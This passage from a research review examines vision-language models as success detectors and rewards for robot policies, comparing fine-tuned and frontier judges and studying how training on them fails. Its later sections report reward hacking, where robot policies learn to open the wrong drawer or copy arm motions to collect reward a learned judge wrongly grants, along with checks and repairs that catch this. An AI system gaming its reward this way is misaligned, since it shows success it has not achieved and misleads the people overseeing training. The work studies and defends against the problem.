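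RoboReward-8B's result is harder to explain, because the model came first on its own benchmark. One difference between the two benchmarks is the source of their recordings. Lee and colleagues tested the model on new tasks, but the videos came from the same collections as the training data, and the same procedure had produced the failures in both sets, except in RoboArena. Most FailBench recordings come from other sources.

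Unfamiliar recordings can't fully explain this, because RoboReward-8B and its base model both score 71% on the 100 FailBench recordings taken from RoboReward's own benchmark. The scoring method probably matters too. Mean absolute error measures how close a model gets to the right grade, while balanced accuracy measures only whether it separates success from failure. A model that gives a 4 to every attempt deserving a 3 or a 5 is off by only one grade each time, but it can't tell finished attempts from half-finished ones. The 100 recordings also contain only grades 2, 3 and 5, which leaves out the complete failures that are presumably easiest to spot. A real advantage of several points could also go unnoticed in a sample this small.

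#### RoboJev and the frontier models

Chen fine-tuned a 27-billion-parameter VLM on 52,598 recordings to make a success detector called RoboJev. The comparison with the original model is cleaner because both were tested on the same images. Some of the tests used the SO-101, a low-cost arm that also appears in the training data. Others used 459 recordings from laboratories not represented in the training data, covering eight combinations of institution, robot and camera set-up.

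| Detector | Frames from main camera | Familiar robot | Two withheld tasks, same robot | Unseen laboratories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoboJev | 10 | 95.2% | 92.5% | 78.2% |
| Its base model | 10 | 88.1% | 91.3% | 79.4% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 4 | 93.3% | 96.3% | 77.8% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 4 | 92.8% | 96.3% | 79.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4 | 91.9% | 92.5% | 73.9% |

Fine-tuning added 7 points on the familiar robot. On the two tasks that Chen withheld from training, the advantage shrank to one recording out of 80, even though the robot was the same. In unseen laboratories, the fine-tuned model did slightly worse, but the difference could be due to chance, so the result shows no benefit from fine-tuning and no clear harm.

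The comparison with the frontier models is less even, because they received four frames from one camera, while RoboJev and its base model received ten, plus the final image from any other camera. More frames probably help, since the base model's accuracy in unseen laboratories was 2 points lower with four, although the prompt's wording also changed. GPT-6 Astra still came within half a point of RoboJev in unseen laboratories and beat it on the withheld tasks. RoboJev also learned partly from labels produced by GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol, so it isn't fully independent of them.

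Claude Opus 5.5's accuracy of 73.9% probably understates its ability to tell good attempts from bad. Its AUROC in unseen laboratories was 0.861, almost the same as GPT-6 Astra's 0.862. The two models therefore rank attempts about equally well, but a cut-off of 0.5 suits Claude Opus 5.5's scores less well, which lowers its accuracy.

#### Where fine-tuning still pays

Fine-tuning can be very effective when the detector will judge the same policy that supplied its training examples. In *Robot Critics that Sweat the Small Stuff*, Sudhakar, Liang and colleagues (2026) trained a VLM on a policy's own successes and failures in simulated kitchens. Given two similar frames, it picked the one showing more progress 93.6% of the time, compared with 54.7% for Gemini 3. Its accuracy was 91.4% with objects that weren't in its training data. The gap between the two models is large enough to take seriously,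 even though comparing two frames is a different task from judging a whole episode.

Fine-tuning is therefore useful in fewer situations than in 2023, when it was the only way to get a working detector because both Flamingo and MiniGPT-4 were at about chance without it. General-purpose models now reach 74–79% in laboratories they were not specially prepared for, and further training on robot recordings often adds nothing there. For one robot with a stable set of tasks, a few labelled recordings are still worth collecting. Even a detector that needs no more training can benefit from them, because its scores may need a new cut-off in each new place. RoboJev's stated probabilities were off by an average of about 3 percentage points on the familiar robot and about 15 in the unseen laboratories, where it often underestimated the chance of success.

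## Training policies on a detector's verdicts

A detector's mistakes matter more when a policy learns from them than when they only distort a score, and how much more depends on how the policy learns. In reward-filtered behaviour cloning, the detector sorts a fixed set of recordings, so it can only misjudge behaviour already in them. In reinforcement learning, the policy keeps making new attempts and shifts towards whatever the detector rewards. If the detector reliably marks one kind of failure as a success, the policy can learn to fail that way more often. Researchers call it reward hacking when the reward goes up without a matching improvement at the task.

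### Filtering demonstrations

Du and colleagues used the detector's verdicts only to filter demonstrations for policy training. A fine-tuned Flamingo model classified the human operators' gear demonstrations as successes or failures for each task, and a policy learned to imitate those it classified as successes. The table shows the resulting policies' success rates.

| Task | Small gear | Medium gear | Large gear |
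|---|---|---|---|
| Insert | 55% | 65% | 70% |
| Remove | 60% | 75% | 60% |

Each figure comes from only 20 trials, so a score of 60% is compatible with a true success rate of about 39% to 78%. The conditions were also fairly easy, because a person reset the scene by hand and left no other gears in the way.

In a harder test, the robot ran different tasks one after another, so other gears could already be on their pegs. In 100 attempts each at inserting the large gear, the policy trained on data filtered by Flamingo succeeded 30% of the time and the one trained on data filtered by the bespoke detector 33%. Du and colleagues take this as preliminary evidence that the bespoke detector's higher accuracy on familiar recordings made little difference to the policy. But with so few trials, the margin of error on that 3-point gap is about ±13 points.

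A bigger problem is that they report no policy trained on unfiltered demonstrations, so it isn't clear how much the filter helped. Since many of the "failures" were probably successful attempts at another gear task, the filter may mostly have picked out recordings of the right task. Another useful comparison would have been a policy trained on demonstrations filtered by the human labels used to train Flamingo.

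The conference version of the paper lists reward hacking and the effects of false positives and false negatives as issues to investigate before using the detector as a reward for learning policies.

### Why a weak policy gets the worst feedback

Suppose a detector correctly labels 90% of successes and 90% of failures. In 1,000 attempts, a policy that succeeds 5% of the time receives a reward for 45 of its 50 successes and 95 of its 950 failures. Only 45 of the 140 rewarded attempts, or 32%, are real successes. This share rises quickly as the policy improves, even if the detector stays the same.

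| Policy's success rate | Share of rewarded attempts that are real successes |
|---|---|
| 5% | 32% |
| 10% | 50% |
| 25% | 75% |
| 50% | 90% |

A policy that succeeds in 5% of its attempts can still learn from this detector if the detector's errors are random. A success is nine times as likely to pass as a failure, so filtering multiplies the ratio of successes to failures by nine. If a new policy imitates the rewarded attempts and reproduces their mix exactly, it succeeds 32% of the time. Repeating the process raises the success rate to 81% after the second round and 97% after the third.

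The outcome is very different if the failures the detector wrongly passes are all of one kind. Suppose a tenth of the original policy's failures consist of opening the wrong drawer, and the detector always passes these and rejects every other failure. Its accuracy on the original policy's attempts is still 90% for successes and 90% for failures, and the first round still gives 32% success. But the new policy fails only by opening the wrong drawer, and the detector passes all of these failures while still rejecting a tenth of the successes. The success rate therefore falls to 30% in the second round and keeps falling in further rounds.

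### Reinforcement learning with a learned reward

Baumli, Baveja and colleagues (2023) reported encouraging early results in *Vision-Language Models as a Source of Rewards*, which used CLIP as a yes-or-no reward without fine-tuning it. CLIP compared the current image with the agent's goal and with a fixed sample of other goals from the same environment. When the resulting probability for the agent's goal passed a threshold, the agent received a reward of 1 and the episode ended.

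Agents trained only on this reward learned to find, lift and place objects in a simulated house and to open apps on a simulated phone. The CLIP reward differed somewhat from true success, but the two rose together, and Baumli and colleagues saw no reward hacking within their training budget. Larger CLIP models were more accurate on recorded attempts and produced better agents. Comparing against other goals may have helped, since an image of the agent lifting the wrong object should match some other goal better.

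Lee and colleagues, whose RoboReward models grade attempts from 1 to 5, tested whether a yes-or-no reward is the best choice. They fine-tuned a VLM to predict either success or progress on three simulated robot tasks, then used its predictions to improve a policy that had learned from demonstrations. The learned progress rewards worked nearly as well as the simulator's true reward, while the learned yes-or-no reward did significantly worse.

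This counts against SuccessVQA's yes-or-no output, but the simulator's true reward was also yes-or-no and worked well, so a correct verdict is informative enough for these tasks. The problem seems to be errors in the learned verdicts, perhaps because a wrong verdict is off by the whole reward, while a wrong grade may be off by only one step.

Lee and colleagues also trained policies with several versions of the progress model, from the untrained VLM to fully trained ones. Reward accuracy on held-out recordings correlated strongly with the policies' success (r = 0.83). They concluded that testing a reward model on recordings is useful for predicting how well it will train a policy.

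They then used a real WidowX arm for two tasks that were new to the policy. A person gave a reward of 1 for success and 0 otherwise, while the two VLMs graded progress. The table shows success rates over 20 trials.

| Source of reward | Move a toy monkey onto a towel | Open a drawer |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 5% | 10% |
| Human | 75% | 90% |
| RoboReward-8B | 50% | 80% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |

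RoboReward-8B clearly helped, and it beat Gemini by 35 to 40 points. It did worse than the human reward on both tasks, but that gap is less certain because there were so few trials.

Gemini made errors in both directions. It gave 5 out of 5 to an attempt in which the gripper missed the handle and the drawer stayed shut, and 2 out of 5 to one that opened the drawer. When Lee and colleagues asked it to describe the failed attempt, it wrote that the fingers closed around the handle and pulled. The false 5 resembles the bias towards "success" in FailBench. Because the starting policies had low success rates, there were many failed attempts that such errors could reward.

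### When success and failure rise together

*CRITICHACK* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, October 2026) showed that a policy can get better at its task while learning a specific mistake. In the paper, a simulated robot has to open the middle drawer of a cabinet whose upper drawer is already partly open. The paper counts an attempt as a wrong-object failure if the robot fails at the task and pulls the upper drawer more than 20 mm further out.

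The starting policy succeeded in 17.2% of trials and had wrong-object failures in 14.1%. Luo and colleagues fine-tuned it with reinforcement learning, using different rewards, and tested each policy on the same 512 starting conditions. The simulator tracks the position of every drawer, so it could label the outcomes without the reward model. The changes are in percentage points.

| Reward | Success | Wrong-object failures |
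|---|---|---|
| Robometer's probability of success | +10.2 | +10.9 |
| RoboReward-8B's grade | +5.9 | +11.6 |
| Simulator's measure of how far the middle drawer opened | +13.9 | +1.6 |

All five training runs with Robometer raised both success and wrong-object failures. Training with the simulator's measure raised success at least as much without a clear rise in wrong-object failures, so the learned reward must have caused that rise. The gain in success is also less impressive than it looks, because over a larger set of eight runs with Robometer, about half of the gain came from attempts in which the robot opened the middle drawer but also pulled out the upper one.

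The effect also appeared on a real Franka arm. In 120 trials per condition, wrong-object failures rose from 8.3% for the starting policy to 24.2% after training with Robometer, compared with 10.0% after training with the simulator's measure.

#### How the reward reshapes behaviour

Luo and colleagues explain the result with a standard formula from reinforcement learning. Suppose that training maximises the average reward minus a penalty for moving away from the starting policy. The best policy then reweights the starting policy's attempts:

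new probability of an attempt ∝ old probability × exp(r / β),

where r is the attempt's reward and β sets the strength of the penalty. When β is large, the policy changes only a little, and a type of outcome becomes more common exactly when its average reward is higher than the average over all attempts.

Robometer's average score was 0.64 for successes, 0.61 for wrong-object failures and 0.32 over all attempts. Successes and wrong-object failures both score far above the overall average, so training on these scores should make both more common. Wrong-object failures can increase even though they score slightly lower than successes, because they can replace some of the many attempts in which the robot achieved very little.

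In a simplified calculation where every attempt gets its group's average score (about 0.18 for the remaining failures) and β is 0.5, successes rise from 17% to 30% of attempts, wrong-object failures rise from 14% to 23%, and other failures fall from 69% to 47%. Luo and colleagues used the individual scores instead and predicted gains of 9.7 points in successes and 7.2 in wrong-object failures. The measured gains over the eight runs were 10.0 and 10.2. The formula underestimates the rise in wrong-object failures, probably because fine-tuning also creates new behaviour, which reweighting old attempts can't capture.

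Stronger optimisation can produce the more familiar form of reward hacking, in which success falls. A separate experiment started from a different policy, and Robometer scored that policy's wrong-object failures above its successes. The policy could only choose among 24 fixed patterns of random noise that steer the robot's movements. In one run, successes fell from 12 to 4 out of 64, while wrong-object failures rose from 8 to 54. Anyone monitoring the success rate would have noticed this problem, but would have had no such warning in the main experiment.

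#### Why the accuracy test looked fine

Robometer's AUROC on the starting policy's attempts was 0.850, which looks good for a detector. But AUROC compares successes with all failures, and 352 of the 424 failures were of the easy kind. Against those, the AUROC was 0.914. Against the 72 wrong-object failures it was only 0.539, close to guessing. The overall figure is the weighted average of the two:

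(72/424) × 0.539 + (352/424) × 0.914 ≈ 0.850.

Even if Robometer had scored every wrong-object failure above every success, the overall AUROC would still have been about 0.76.

Rescoring the same videos with other instructions helped locate the fault. When the instruction was to pick up a cup, the scores fell almost to zero, so Robometer does use the instruction. But when it was to open the top drawer, attempts that had opened the middle drawer still scored higher, at 0.75 against 0.60. Robometer detects that a drawer has opened but doesn't reliably match "top" or "middle" to the right drawer. RoboReward-8B has the same fault, even though it was trained on videos with deliberately mismatched instructions.

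Detectors in FailBench, by contrast, mostly caught wrong-object failures. Telling identical drawers apart by position may be harder than telling a vase from a cactus.

### A check before training, and a repair

The formula needs only the starting policy's attempts, so it can give a warning before training begins. Luo and colleagues run the starting policy 120 to 512 times, label each outcome and score each attempt with the proposed reward. They then compare the average score of wrong-object failures with that of the attempts those failures could replace. The check needs far fewer attempts than a single training run, which takes 5,040. On a real robot, a person can label the outcomes by watching the videos.

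The right attempts to compare depend on the task. In a second task, the robot had to stack a bright red cube on a block while a similar cube stood nearby. The starting policy chose a cube largely by its position, so stacking the wrong cube mostly replaced stacking the right one. Wrong-cube stacks therefore had to be compared with successful stacks, not with all attempts. Before training, Luo and colleagues predicted the result for three arrangements of the cubes. Wrong-cube stacks rose from 20% to 69% in the arrangement they flagged and fell from 18% to zero in the other two.

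The check gave the right answer in all nine of their studies, and they made seven of those predictions in advance. But someone has to know which failure to look for, since a person who labels wrong drawers but not slipped grasps will get no warning about slipped grasps.

The repair removes the credit that an attempt gets for moving the wrong object. After each simulated attempt, Luo and colleagues return every object that the instruction doesn't name to its starting position, re-render the video frames and score them with the same Robometer. If the robot opened only the upper drawer, the new frames show that drawer back in its original position and the middle drawer still shut. The average score for wrong-object failures dropped from 0.61 to 0.19, below the new overall average of 0.27, while successes still scored 0.61.

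Training on the new scores raised success by 14.1 points and wrong-object failures by only 1.9. Training on the simulator's measure had about the same effect. Rendering the frames again without moving anything back did not help. A simpler rule, which gave no reward if any other object had moved more than 1 mm, made the policy much worse. The starting policy had nudged another drawer in nearly all of its successes, so the rule rejected those too.

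The repair needs a simulator that can restore and redraw the scene, so a robot that learns entirely in the real world can't use it directly. It would also need changes for tasks in which the robot has to move something the instruction doesn't mention, such as an object blocking a drawer. Policies trained with the repair kept their low rate of wrong-object failures on the real arm.

### Can both studies be right?

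Lee and colleagues compared reward models by the success of the policies they produced, and found that more accurate rewards train better policies. Luo and colleagues looked at what policies did when they failed, and found that a reward that looks accurate can still train a policy to make a mistake. These findings are compatible because they address different questions. In Luo and colleagues' experiments too, both learned rewards raised success, though by less than the simulator's measure did.

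Lee and colleagues' real-robot tasks also gave the policy little opportunity to act on the wrong object. Their drawer task seems to have used a box with a single drawer, so there was no wrong drawer to open. RoboReward-8B raised success on that task from 10% to 80%, but on Luo and colleagues' cabinet it gave successes and wrong-object failures the same average score, 0.95.

Average accuracy is therefore a reasonable way to choose between reward models, but it doesn't by itself show that one is safe to optimise against. That also depends on which failures the model mistakes for successes, and whether the policy can produce more of them. Failures can also become more harmful without lowering the success rate, since a robot that opens the wrong drawer may do more harm than one that never reaches the cabinet.

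### A frozen VLM as the final judge

In October 2026, Liu, Jiang and colleagues returned to yes-or-no verdicts in *Harnessing VLM in Embodied RL*. They argue that VLMs are naturally better at answering questions than at predicting precise rewards. Their method, VLMeg, uses GPT-5.5 without further training and queries it at most once per episode.

Liu and colleagues first adapt a video-generation model to each task with three to five expert videos. Given the opening image of a new episode, the model generates a video of the task being completed successfully. A small network then compares the robot's camera images with the later frames of that video. If no image is similar enough, the episode gets no success reward and GPT-5.5 is not called. Otherwise, GPT-5.5 receives the opening image, the last generated frame and the robot's closest matching image, and answers 1 or 0.

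Because early successes are rare, the policy also receives a smaller reward at each step for following the generated video. The total reward at a step is

exploration reward + 10 × GPT-5.5's verdict on the episode.

On 12 simulated tasks, policies trained from scratch learned better with VLMeg than with RoboReward, Robometer or three other reward set-ups. VLMeg also beat RoboReward on three tasks with a real robot arm, where people could step in to guide it during training.

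Removing GPT-5.5 from the method let the policy collect reward by copying the expert's arm movements without moving the object. When GPT-5.5 judged the last image of every episode instead of a selected one, its verdicts were less accurate and the policies did worse. Removing the exploration reward made learning too slow.

Because of that last result, the study doesn't clearly show that yes-or-no verdicts work better than progress scores. VLMeg also had the generated videos and a step-by-step exploration reward, which most of its competitors lacked, and its verdicts alone were not enough for efficient learning. Lee and colleagues started from policies that already had some skill and used a much weaker VLM. Neither study compares the two kinds of reward with everything else held equal.

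The reference images seem to help. On a set of 20 images of a tap, GPT-5.5 was right 100% of the time with them and 42% without. However, in all 20 images the arm was close to its position in the expert video. When the arm was elsewhere, the model recognised only 20% of successes, even with nothing blocking the view. The selection step is meant to avoid such images.

Choosing the most promising image can also reward an episode that ends in failure. If the robot closes a drawer and then pulls it open again, the closest match may be an image of the shut drawer, and the episode could still earn the full reward. Du and colleagues' rule for the gear tasks would reject that episode because it requires success in the final clip. Liu and colleagues report success rates but don't break down the remaining failures by type, so their results can't show whether VLMeg avoids this problem.
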